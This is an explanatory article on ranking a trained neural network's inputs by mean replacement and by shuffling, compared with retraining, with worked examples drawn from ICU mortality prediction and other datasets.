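# Ranking the inputs of a trained neural network by mean replacement and shuffling, compared with retraining

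## What it means to rank the inputs of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that turns a set of input values into a prediction. Ranking its inputs means ordering them by how much they matter to the quality of its predictions. Two of the simplest methods alter one input at a time in a trained network and measure how much worse the predictions become. One replaces the input with its average value, and the other shuffles its values among the examples. A slower method trains a new network without the input and compares it with the old one. These methods often give different rankings, largely because "matter" has more than one meaning here.

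### The network, its features and its loss

One example is a network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. PhysioNet's public competition *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (2012) used data from 12,000 intensive care stays, with about forty measurements from the first 48 hours of each. They include heart rate, temperature, urine output, blood tests such as creatinine and lactate, and the Glasgow Coma Score, a scale of consciousness from 3 to 15. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality of ICU Patients* (Silva, Moody and colleagues, 2012) puts the death rate at 14.2%. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg, 2017) used the 4,000 patients whose outcomes the organisers had published, 554 of whom died.

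Their network received values for 37 measurements in each of the 48 hours, each with a flag for whether anyone had taken the measurement in that hour. That makes 3,552 numbers per patient, and ranking them all separately would not be very useful. A hospital decides whether to monitor urine output as a whole, so it makes sense to treat all the numbers that belong to urine output as one feature. A feature, then, is a single input or a group of inputs that one chooses to treat as a unit.

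A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty. For a network that outputs a probability of death, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If a patient dies and the network had put the risk at 90%, the penalty is about 0.11. If it had put the risk at 10%, the penalty would be about 2.3. The network's loss is the average penalty over a set of patients. A predictor that ignored every measurement and gave all 4,000 patients the same 13.9% risk would have a loss of about 0.40, so a useful network must have a lower loss than that.

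Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss on one set of patients, the training data. A flexible network can do this partly by fitting chance patterns in those patients' data. The loss on held-out data, from patients not used in training, is therefore a fairer measure. Chang and colleagues put 80% of the patients into the training data, 10% into a validation set (usually used for tuning settings) and 10% into a test set, and repeated the random split 40 times. The competition's organisers were stricter and withheld the records of 4,000 further patients from everyone else. Once training has ended and the weights no longer change, the network is frozen. Mean replacement and shuffling both work on a frozen network.

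### Why the weights do not give the ranking

It is tempting to read the ranking straight off the weights. In a small network with one hidden layer, the prediction has the form

output = f( v₀ + Σₐ vₐ · g( wₐ₀ + Σᵦ wₐᵦ · xᵦ ) )

Each hidden unit *a* computes a weighted sum of the inputs xᵦ, with weights wₐᵦ, and passes it through an S-shaped function g. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the results, with weights vₐ, and applies its own function f.

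Units of measurement are one obstacle to ranking inputs by their weights. Body temperature varies by a degree or two and platelet counts by a hundred or more, so temperature needs a far larger weight to have the same effect. Rescaling the inputs solves this problem. Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks* (1991), rescaled ten financial ratios of widely differing magnitudes before using them to predict the credit ratings of 196 companies. But even their network, with only three hidden units, had 37 weights. Each input acts through all three units, and because the curve g flattens at both ends, the effect of a weight depends on the values of the other inputs.

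The weights of two similar inputs can also cancel each other out. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which x₂ is an almost exact copy of x₁ and neither is related to the outcome. Their fitted linear model still contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. Since the two inputs are nearly equal, this term adds almost nothing to any prediction. Judging importance by the weights would still give each of these irrelevant inputs about a third of the importance of the relevant ones, whose true coefficients are 1.

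How well weights rank the inputs depends on the problem. Chang and colleagues simulated 40 inputs, 20 of which affected the target, always as products of pairs, and compared several rankings with the true order. One ranking came from Deep Feature Selection, which places an extra layer in front of the network with one weight per input and ranks the inputs by the size of those weights. Over all 40 inputs, its rank correlation with the true order was 0.89, close to 0.91 for mean replacement and 0.90 for shuffling. Among the five most important inputs, its correlation fell to 0.45, while both of the others reached 0.95. However, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, a simulation study with known relations between inputs and outcome, favoured a score that combines the raw weights into and out of the hidden layer. Weights can therefore reflect the importance of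 inputs, at least in small networks, but they are not guaranteed to.

### What people use rankings for

One reason to rank inputs is to decide which ones to drop. Chang and colleagues consider hospitals that cannot run every test, because of limited time or the burden on the patient, and need the smallest set that still predicts well. Forecasters also want to drop irrelevant inputs, which can make predictions worse by adding noise. Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) ranked 48 candidate series in a network that forecast US industrial production a year ahead, and removed 35 of them. The network shrank from 151 weights to 46, and its forecasts on held-out months improved.

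Scientists use rankings to decide what to investigate. Chang and colleagues ranked 903 genes in a network that predicted whether cell lines would respond to the cancer drug bortezomib. Earlier research had tied the top-ranked gene, NR1H2, to non-response in multiple myeloma. This match is encouraging, but with 903 genes and a large literature, some matches will occur by chance.

A ranking can also help check a model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, wanted to know how far COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, depends on race and sex. The formula is secret, so they studied a broad class of models that reproduce the score fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. They also mention using a ranking to find which inputs need to be measured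 with high precision.

### Whole datasets and single predictions

All of these uses require a score that covers a whole dataset. A large separate literature explains single predictions. For example, Silva and colleagues describe an 83-year-old man with a pacemaker who survived although a simple severity score put his chance of dying above 98%. Explaining which measurements pushed his estimate so high does not require knowing whether he lived. The dataset-level scores discussed here are based on the loss over many patients, so computing them requires those patients' outcomes.

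An input's importance for one patient can differ widely from its average importance across all patients. Only 4.7% of the patients in the competition had a reading of troponin-I, a blood marker of heart damage, so a reading might decide the prediction for one patient and still barely change the average loss over 12,000. For epidemiology and scientific discovery, *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) recommends population-level explanations.

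Averaging explanations of single predictions does not quite measure how much each feature helps the network predict correctly. People often do this with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. Ewald and colleagues point out that SHAP values describe only the predictions and ignore the true outcomes. A feature that shifted the predictions at random would therefore get a high average, even though the network would predict better without it.

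### Reliance and unique information

A score based on the loss over the whole dataset can still measure either of two things. The first is reliance, which is how much this particular network's performance depends on the feature. Fisher and colleagues express reliance as a ratio, so a reliance of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The second is unique information, which is the information about the target that the feature provides and the other features do not. It determines how much worse any good predictor would perform without the feature.

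An example with two thermometers in one room shows how much the results of mean replacement and retraining can differ. Suppose the target is the room's temperature, which has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and thermometers A and B both measure it exactly. A network that computes w·A + (1 − w)·B then predicts the temperature exactly for every value of w. If A is replaced by its average reading, the prediction is off by w times the temperature's distance from its average, so the mean squared error rises from zero to 4w². Replacing B instead raises it to 4(1 − w)². Retraining without one of the thermometers does not raise the error, because the other still gives the exact temperature.

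| Weights on A and B | Rise in loss with A held at its average | Rise in loss with B held at its average | Loss added by retraining without A, or without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

All four networks make identical predictions on every real reading, but they rank the thermometers differently. The last column is zero throughout. Removing both thermometers as useless because of those zeros would leave a loss of 4. Small measurement errors hardly change these results. If each thermometer is off by about 0.1 degrees, independently of the other, the squared error is 0.005 for their average and 0.01 for one alone. Each thermometer's unique information is then worth 0.005, while an evenly weighted network's reliance on each is still about 1.

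So how much a network relies on an input depends on the network as well as the data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and ranked the features by average SHAP values. They mostly used boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features carry interchangeable information, their order is effectively random.

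Medical data contain many variables that largely repeat each other. The intensive care records include six blood pressure variables (systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, each measured both with and without a line in the artery). When Chang and colleagues ranked the measurements with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, five of the top ten were blood pressures. That ranking would be a poor guide for a hospital deciding which measurements to take. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), found the same effect in a diabetes dataset, where shuffling ranked variable 2 first, variable 8 second and variable 6 third. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because variable 8 largely repeats variable 2. Adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%.

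The right quantity to measure depends on the purpose. An auditor who asks whether a deployed model uses race needs to measure reliance, and showing that another model could do without race would not excuse this one. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a test needs to measure the unique information the test adds to the tests it will keep. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction between applicants who want to know why a model made its decision and scientists who want to find the features that really matter. Retraining cannot answer the auditor's question because, as Fisher and colleagues note, it compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

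Unique information also differs from association with the outcome. Two identical thermometers are each strongly associated with the temperature, but neither has unique information when the other is available. Ewald and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the target is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but the two together determine it, so each has a great deal of unique information.

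None of these quantities shows what causes the outcome. In the ranking that Chang and colleagues obtained from their network, mechanical ventilation came fourth. Doctors ventilate patients who are already gravely ill, so ventilation helps to predict death, but switching off the ventilator would not save the patient. Silva and colleagues add that systolic blood pressure can reflect the treatment more than the patient's own state. The same problem arises outside medicine. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, collected the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon and found almost no relation between price and sales, or a slightly positive one. Raising the price of a toy car would probably still reduce its sales, but famous brands both sell more and charge more, which can mask this effect.

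### Origins

Mean replacement and shuffling, which both take little compute, are older than today's deep networks. Moody and Utans used mean replacement in 1991 to choose which inputs to prune from their bond-rating network, and Breiman introduced shuffling for random forests in 2001. In 2017, Chang and colleagues ran both methods on deep networks, under the names "Mean" and "Shuffle", as baselines for their own ranking method.

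## The two scores: mean replacement and shuffling

Mean replacement and shuffling differ only in the values they put in place of a feature's own. For a given feature, let aᵢ be its value in example i, let rᵢ stand for the values of all the other features in that example, and let yᵢ be the true outcome. The network's output is then f(aᵢ, rᵢ), and its ordinary loss over N examples is

L₀ = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(aᵢ, rᵢ))

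where L is the penalty for one prediction, such as the squared error or the cross-entropy. The examples can be training data or held-out data. The choice affects the scores but not the formulas.

### Mean replacement

If ā is the feature's average over the examples, the mean replacement score is

M = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(ā, rᵢ)) − L₀

To rank all the features:

1. Run the network on all N examples and record L₀.
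2. Compute the average of one feature.
3. Write that average into every example, leave the other features alone, and run the network again.
4. Subtract L₀ from the new loss. The difference is the feature's score.
5. Restore the feature's own values, go back to step 2 for the next feature, and sort the features by score at the end.

A forward pass is one run of the network on one example. Ranking p features on N examples takes N passes for the ordinary loss and N more for each feature, or N(p + 1) in all. The intensive care network of Chang and colleagues had 37 features and 3,200 training patients, so ranking its features takes about 122,000 passes. Training it took up to 100 rounds through the same patients, or up to 320,000 forward passes, plus the backward passes that compute how to change the weights. Ranking all 37 features therefore takes less than half as much computation as a full-length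 training run.

Moody and Utans pruned inputs in the order of their scores, which avoids searching every possible subset, of which there are about 281 trillion for 48 candidate inputs. Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, describes this procedure, called sensitivity-based pruning, in more detail. It starts with a network trained on every input and removes the input with the lowest score. It then retrains the remaining weights from their previous values, estimates the error on new data, and moves to the next input on the list. So the scores come from a frozen network, but the pruning involves retraining. Moody advises against stopping the first time the estimated error rises, because the ranking ignores interactions between inputs and the error may fall again after further removals.

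Utans, Moody and colleagues applied this to their forecasts of US industrial production. Their 48 candidate inputs came from only about ten raw series, such as the Standard & Poor's 500 stock index, each in several filtered and unfiltered versions. The data covered 480 months from 1950 to 1989, of which they picked 360 at random for training and kept 120 for testing. The best number of inputs was 13 according to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, and 15 according to a formula that needs less computation. They kept 13, and the error on the test months was also lowest at that number. Each input had three weights, one for each hidden unit, so removing the other 35 inputs removed 105 weights.

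Putting the other inputs back lowered the training error but did not improve the forecasts on the test months. The ranking was good enough to find a smaller and better network, but Utans and colleagues did not try another ranking on the same task. The test was also fairly easy, because the test months were scattered among the training months and economic series change slowly. Forecasting a period after all the training months would probably have been harder.

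### Why the average and not zero

Moody explains why setting an input to zero is a poor way to remove it. Each hidden unit adds a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum of inputs, and training tunes that constant to the values the inputs usually take.

Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 on body temperature in degrees Celsius and a bias of −37. For a typical patient, the temperature and the bias cancel, so the unit sits on the steep part of its S-shaped curve, where one degree of fever clearly changes its output. Replacing the temperature with zero would move the sum to −37, far out on the flat part of the curve. The loss might then rise a great deal, but mostly because the network is responding to a temperature no patient has. Replacing the temperature with the average of 37 keeps the sum near zero and removes only the differences in temperature between patients.

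Replacing an input with its mean is the same as setting it to zero if its mean is already zero. This was the case for Utans and colleagues, who rescaled all 48 series to have a mean of zero before training.

Moody writes that replacing a variable by its average removes its influence on the output. This is true in that the output no longer varies with the variable, but the output still depends on the constant that replaces it, and the average is not always neutral.

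### Shuffling

Shuffling avoids the choice of a constant. It takes the feature's N values, puts them in random order and hands them out again, one to each example. The feature keeps exactly the same set of values, but they no longer have anything to do with the outcome or with the other features. If a′ᵢ is the value that example i receives, the score is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(a′ᵢ, rᵢ)) − L₀

1. Run the network on all N examples and record L₀.
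2. Put one feature's values in random order and write them back into the examples.
3. Run the network on the altered examples and subtract L₀ from the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with m different random orders and average the m results.
5. Restore the feature's own values, move on to the next feature, and sort at the end.

This takes N(1 + mp) forward passes. With a single shuffle per feature, that is the same number as for mean replacement. Repeating the shuffle makes the score less noisy, and the spread of the results indicates how far to trust small differences. *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026), for example, used 20 shuffles per feature on neural networks that process airflow and other fluid-flow data, and plotted the standard deviation as error bars. For the intensive care network, 20 shuffles per feature would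 take about 2.4 million forward passes, about as many as seven full training runs. Retraining without each feature in turn would take 37 runs.

One can also remove the randomness altogether. Over all possible orders, each example receives each of the N values equally often, so the average score is

S = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ L(yᵢ, f(aₖ, rᵢ)) − L₀

Computing the exact average takes N² passes per feature, or about 10 million per feature for the intensive care network, so in practice people use a few random orders. The calculations below use the exact average, which is more useful for theory.

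Breiman designed shuffling for random forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the examples, and the remaining examples, called its out-of-bag examples, serve as held-out data. After building a tree, Breiman's program shuffled the values of one variable among that tree's out-of-bag examples, ran them down the tree and saved its votes. After the last tree, it compared the class with the most votes for each example with the true class. The variable's score was the percentage increase in the error rate over the rate without shuffling. Dividing every increase by the same error rate does not change the order, so this score ranks the variables the same way as the difference between the two error rates.

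One of Breiman's examples used a random forest to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, to about 13%. A forest trained on the fourth vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about as low as with all 16, but shuffling that vote would make it wrong nearly half the time. The full forest must therefore have used the other votes too.

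Shuffling can be used with any model, not only trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, define the score for any model and any loss, and note that it takes little compute, has no settings to tune and is easy to explain. The objection in their title is to shuffling correlated features. With ten independent features, shuffling gave the same ranking for a network with 20 hidden units as for a linear model, and that ranking matched the true coefficients.

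### How the two scores are related

With squared error, the loss after shuffling splits into two parts. Take one example, keep its other features fixed, and let the shuffled feature run through all N of its values. The network then gives N outputs. Call their average pᵢ and their variance Vᵢ. The error for any one of these outputs is

yᵢ − f(aₖ, rᵢ) = (yᵢ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − f(aₖ, rᵢ))

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket and twice their product. The product averages to zero, because the outputs lie around their own average. The mean squared error for this example is therefore (yᵢ − pᵢ)² + Vᵢ, and over all the examples

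loss after shuffling = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)² + (1/N) Σᵢ Vᵢ

The first part is the loss of a predictor that averages the network's output over the feature's values. The second is the variance of the output over those values. Suppose the true value is 10 and the network outputs 8 or 14, depending on which of two equally common values the feature takes. The average prediction is 11, with a squared error of 1, and the variance is 9. Shuffling gives a squared error of 4 half the time and 16 the other half, so the average is 10, the sum of the two parts.

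The true outcome appears only in the first part. The second part is a penalty that applies whenever the output varies with the feature. Mean replacement has no such penalty because it inserts the same value for every example.

In a linear model this gives an exact relation between the two scores. Suppose the output is β·aᵢ plus terms that do not involve the feature, and let s² be the feature's variance. Averaging a linear output over the feature's values gives the same result as inserting the feature's average. The first part of the shuffled loss is therefore the loss under mean replacement, and the second part is β²s². Hence

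S = M + β²s²

The next step is to find M. If eᵢ is the model's ordinary error on example i, mean replacement changes it to eᵢ + β(aᵢ − ā). Squaring, averaging and subtracting the ordinary loss leaves

M = β²s² + 2β · (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ(aᵢ − ā)

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the training data. These coefficients make the errors uncorrelated with every input, so the last sum is zero. Then M = β²s² and S = 2β²s² = 2M. Hooker and Mentch prove the same formula for S and credit earlier papers with stating it. Intuitively, mean replacement removes the feature's correct contribution, while shuffling also adds a wrong one that is just as large on average.

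Every shuffling score is twice the corresponding mean replacement score, so the two rankings are identical. Both scores grow with the square of the coefficient. Two of the ten features in Hooker and Mentch's simulation had the same variance and coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5, so in a linear model the second scores nine times as high as the first.

The factor of two depends on the least-squares fit. Suppose a linear model gives weight β to an input that turns out to be pure noise on new data, and that its predictions would otherwise be perfect. The term β·aᵢ then only adds error. Mean replacement removes that error and gives a score of −β²s². Shuffling replaces the noise with equally large noise and gives zero, the same score as for an input that the model ignores. Mean replacement is more informative here, because its negative score shows that the model would predict better without the input's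 variation.

With cross-entropy the exact split no longer holds, but the average penalty after shuffling is still never lower than the penalty for the average prediction, because the penalty curve bends upwards. Suppose a patient dies, and shuffling makes the network's predicted risk 90% half the time and 10% the other half. The average penalty is about 1.20, while a single prediction of 50%, the average of the two, would have a penalty of about 0.69.

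### When the rankings disagree

In a nonlinear network, the output at a feature's average can differ a lot from the average of the outputs. Suppose a feature is +1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half, and the network computes its square. The target is always 1, so the network makes no errors. Mean replacement inserts 0, so the network outputs 0 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1. Shuffling inserts only +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the score is 0.

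Shuffling gives the correct score here, because the feature gives the network no information and the output never changes with it on real examples. The mean replacement score of 1 comes entirely from setting the feature to 0, a value that no example contains. Training does not determine what a network outputs at that value, so another network with the same predictions on every real example could get a different score.

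The size of the disagreement has a simple formula when the network predicts perfectly and the features are independent. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that, with squared error and a perfect predictor, the shuffling score is twice a quantity called the total index. For independent features, the total index is the variance of the output when only this feature varies, averaged over the values of the others. That is the average of Vᵢ. The same kind of calculation for mean replacement gives

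M = S/2 + (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − f(ā, rᵢ))²

The added term is the average squared gap between the model's output averaged over the feature's values and its output with the feature set to its mean. In a linear model this gap is zero, so the shuffling score is again twice the mean replacement score. In the squared-feature example, S is 0 and the gap is 1. Since the added term cannot be negative, the mean replacement score under these conditions is always at least half the shuffling score, and it is more than half for features with curved effects.

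This can reverse a ranking even when both features matter. Suppose the target is 1.6b + c², where b and c are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has learned this formula exactly. Mean replacement ranks c first, with a score of 3 against 2.56 for b, while shuffling ranks b first, with 5.12 against 4 for c. Body temperature could behave like c in a network trained on hospital patients, because both fever and severe hypothermia are dangerous. Replacing it with its average would give every patient a safe temperature, which biases the predictions as well as removing information.

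In many cases the two rankings will still be close. When Chang and colleagues simulated a target that was a noisy sum of 20 of its 40 inputs, mean replacement had a rank correlation of 0.928 with the true order and shuffling had 0.931. The two scores agreed almost as closely in the simulation with products of pairs. But neither simulation was likely to separate them, because in both the best possible prediction is linear in each input when the others are fixed. The gap is therefore zero, and the rankings should in theory be the same. A simulation with U-shaped effects would have been a harder test.

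### Interactions

Now let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let both the target and the network's output be their product. Replacing x₁ by its average of 0 makes every output 0, so the squared error is always 1 and the mean replacement score of x₁ is 1. Shuffling x₁ leaves its sign unchanged half the time, and the squared error is then 0. The other half of the time, the output has the wrong sign and the squared error is 4, so the shuffling score is 2. By symmetry, x₂ has the same scores.

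Each feature gets full credit for the product, because destroying either one destroys it. The mean replacement scores add up to 2, although the best prediction without any inputs has a loss of only 1. A network that computes the sum x₁ + x₂ instead, for a target equal to that sum, gives the same individual scores. Only altering both features together shows the difference:

| What is altered | Mean replacement, sum | Mean replacement, product | Shuffling, sum | Shuffling, product |
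|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ together | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) gives another way to tell them apart. Alongside the usual score, it measures how much a feature contributes without the others, by shuffling every feature, then restoring that one and recording how far the loss falls. Restoring x₁ lowers the loss from 4 to 2 in the network that adds, but leaves it at 2 in the network that multiplies, because x₁ is useless while x₂ is shuffled.

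Crediting an interaction to both features makes sense if the question is what the network would lose without each of them. It also lets these scores find features that simpler methods miss. In Chang and colleagues' simulation with products, ranking the inputs by their individual correlation with the target gave a rank correlation of −0.04 with the true order, compared with about 0.9 for these two scores. The drawback is that the scores are not shares of a total.

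### Features made of several inputs

Some features are given to a network as several numbers. For a category such as blood group, people usually use one-hot encoding, which creates one column for each of the four groups, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. *PermuteAttack* (2020), a method for explaining credit-scoring models, treats shuffling only one of these columns as meaningless. If 40% of patients have group A, shuffling only the A column gives 24% of patients two blood groups and leaves another 24% with none.

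The remedy is to shuffle the columns together as one feature, using the same random order, so that each patient receives another patient's complete blood group. The formulas stay the same, except that aᵢ now stands for a list of numbers. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), which grouped one-hot columns in three emergency medicine tasks, describes this extension of shuffling as trivial. Mean replacement also works on groups of columns, but it suits categories less well because it would give every patient a value of 0.4 for group A and fractions for the other three groups, which doesn't match any real blood group.

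Using the same order for every column matters because, as Au and colleagues point out, it preserves the relations inside the group. In the earlier example of two exact thermometers, one network predicts twice the first reading minus the second. If both columns are shuffled in the same order, the readings still agree, and the mean squared error is 8. If each column is shuffled separately, the network receives contradictory readings, and the error is 24.

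A group's score also can't be found by adding up its members' scores. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), which estimates bicycle traffic across a city, explains that the network still has all the other features while one is shuffled. The sum can be too high or too low. In the thermometer network, the individual mean replacement scores add up to 20, but the pair scores only 4. In a network that weights the two thermometers equally, the individual scores add up to 2, but the pair still scores 4. The pair's score is 4 however a network divides its weight between the thermometers, as long as the weights add up to 1, so it is much steadier than either individual score.

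Time series raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the intensive care data, urine output alone is 96 numbers per patient. Shuffling only the value for hour 20 would probably change little, since it can be estimated roughly from the hours around it. It could also pair a reading with a flag that marks it as missing. Shuffling all 96 numbers together avoids both problems, because each patient receives another patient's whole record of urine output. If the timing matters, one can instead split the series into chunks, such as the first and second day, as *groupShapley* (2021) suggests. Utans and colleagues could also have grouped their 48 economic series. They scored each filtered version separately, which suits choosing inputs for a network but does not show how much the network relied on, say, stock prices as a whole.

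In images, single pixels carry even less information of their own. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 vision networks on two sets of chest X-rays and a set of pet photographs. They divided each 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, giving 196 features of 256 pixels each. For each patch, they moved all its pixels together to the same position in another image, measured the change in the network's performance, and averaged over several shuffles. One round for all the patches takes 197 forward passes per image, including one for the unaltered image, while scoring single pixels would take more than 50,000.

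They drew the results as heat maps of individual images and compared them with outlines of the diseased area or the animal. Their measure is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the outline, using as many pixels as the outline contains. A random ranking would score about the share of the image that the outline covers. On X-rays of patients with COVID-19, where the outlines covered 18% of the image on average, shuffling scored between 0.26 and 0.38, depending on the network. On the pet photographs, where the outlines covered 30%, it scored between 0.29 and 0.37, not much better than chance, even though nearly all the networks classified the pets almost perfectly. One likely reason for the low scores is that a patch covers only a small part of an animal, and the network can still recognise the animal from the rest.

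Larger patches would hide more of the animal but locate it less precisely. In the other set of X-rays, which show collapsed lungs, the average outline covered only 709 pixels, less than the area of three patches, and shuffling did no better than chance. Position also matters when ranking patches over a whole dataset. Chest X-rays are roughly aligned, so a given patch usually shows the same part of the body. In pet photographs, the same patch may show an ear in one picture and carpet in the next, so its average score would mean very little.

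## Training loss, held-out loss and the choice of network

Mean replacement and shuffling both measure a rise in loss. That rise depends on the examples used, how the loss is measured and which network the training happened to produce, and each of these can change the ranking.

### When a network has memorised noise

*Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recounts that deep networks have enough capacity to fit pure noise. Suppose a network predicts how long patients stay in hospital. A blood test accounts for part of the variation in length of stay, with a variance of 1, and the rest is unpredictable noise with a variance of 2. The network has learned the effect of the blood test correctly, but it has also used each patient's admission number, which is unrelated to length of stay, to memorise the noise of every training patient.

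The squared error on the training data is therefore 0. For a new patient, the admission number adds an amount to the prediction that varies as much as the memorised noise but is unrelated to the patient, so the error is 2 + 2 = 4. A network that ignored the admission number would have an error of 2.

| Feature altered | Shuffling, training data | Shuffling, new data | Mean replacement, training data | Mean replacement, new data |
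|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Admission number | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The useless admission number ranks first on the training data. On new data it is noise, so shuffling gives it a score of zero and mean replacement gives it a negative score, as in the earlier linear example. The negative score is exactly −2 if we assume that the network adds nothing at the average admission number.

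A formula from Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, helps to locate the bias. For a feature unrelated to the outcome, the shuffling score under squared error is the average of

(μ − f′)² − (μ − f)² + 2ε(f − f′)

where μ is the best possible prediction, f is the network's output, f′ is its output after shuffling, and ε is the noise in the outcome. In the hospital example the two squares cancel on average, and the last term supplies the whole training score of 4, because the network's output contains the noise. On new data the noise is unrelated to the output, so the last term averages zero.

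scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example from a widely used software library, shows the same effect in a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The developers added two columns of random values to the passenger data. The forest classified every training passenger correctly, and 81.4% of the test passengers. Over ten shuffles, both random columns scored close to zero on the test data but clearly higher on the training data. The developers then required every final group in a tree to contain at least 20 passengers, which makes it hard to memorise individuals. Accuracy was now 81.0% on the training data and 83.2% on the test data, and the scores of the random columns fell.

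Overfitting does not always change the ranking. In *PFI*, Dankers trained boosted trees on four independent features with coefficients of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ranking was correct on both training and test data, even for a model that Dankers deliberately overfitted. That model's training scores did spread over a much wider range, probably in part because each score divides the shuffled loss by the ordinary loss, and overfitting makes the ordinary training loss very small. All four features were relevant, so the experiment could not show whether overfitting moves a useless feature up the ranking.

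### Which data to use

According to Dankers, training data show which features the model has learned to use, and held-out data show how much each feature contributes to performance on unseen cases. A hospital deciding which medical tests to keep should use held-out data because it cares about performance on future patients.

One argument for scoring inputs on the training data is that holding examples back leaves fewer for training. Fisher and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a restricted enough class of models, the reliance measured on the training data is close to the true reliance for every model in the class at once, so one can train and score on the same data. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes more flexible, so it offers little reassurance about a network that can memorise its whole training set.

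The other argument is that held-out loss can fail to show which inputs the network uses. In the hospital example, the held-out shuffling score of the admission number is zero even though the network uses it for every prediction. However, changes in the predictions reveal this use even on held-out data. Shuffling the admission numbers of new patients changes the predictions by a mean square of 4, the same as on the training data. *Permutation Feature Importance*, a textbook chapter, recommends unseen data for shuffling, and measures that do not depend on errors, such as SHAP, for finding which features a model used. An auditor checking whether a network uses race should therefore look at changes in the predictions as well as in the loss.

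Computing both scores can also help diagnose overfitting. *Finding AGN remnant candidates based on radio morphology with machine learning* (2023) did this for a random forest that searches for the remains of once-active galaxies. Most features improved the forest's predictions but scored somewhat higher on the training data than on the held-out data, a sign of slight overfitting according to the paper.

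### The choice of metric

Suppose a network accurately predicts patients' risk of death on two equally large wards. On one ward the risk is 40% or 60%, depending on test A. On the other it is 0.1% or 10%, depending on test B. If both results of each test are equally common, shuffling a test's results gives half the patients on its ward the wrong risk.

| Measure of loss | Rise from shuffling A | Rise from shuffling B |
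|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Error rate | 5 percentage points | 0 |

The error rate changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Test B never moves a prediction across that threshold, so it scores zero, although it separates patients whose risks differ a hundredfold. Squared error changes only slightly, because 0.1% and 10% are close together on its scale. Cross-entropy ranks B first because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. The loss for a patient who dies is 6.9 if the predicted risk was 0.1%, and 2.3 if it was 10%.

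The metric should therefore match how the model will be used. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, because this was also its measure of the models' performance. Shuffling the most important feature, an external risk estimate, raised 1 − AUC from 0.25 to over 0.28. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it suits a lender who rejects the riskiest applicants but not a hospital that needs each predicted risk to be accurate.

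### Noise from shuffling, sampling and training

Even with the data and the metric fixed, the scores contain noise from the random order of the shuffle, the limited number of examples and the randomness of training.

Mean replacement has no shuffling noise. Averaging shuffling scores over m random orders divides their shuffling noise by √m. A guide to scikit-learn, *permutation importance*, lists only the features whose average score is more than twice its standard deviation across shuffles. In its example with diabetes data, the top two features score 0.204 and 0.176, with standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.048. These standard deviations do not include sampling noise, because every shuffle uses the same patients.

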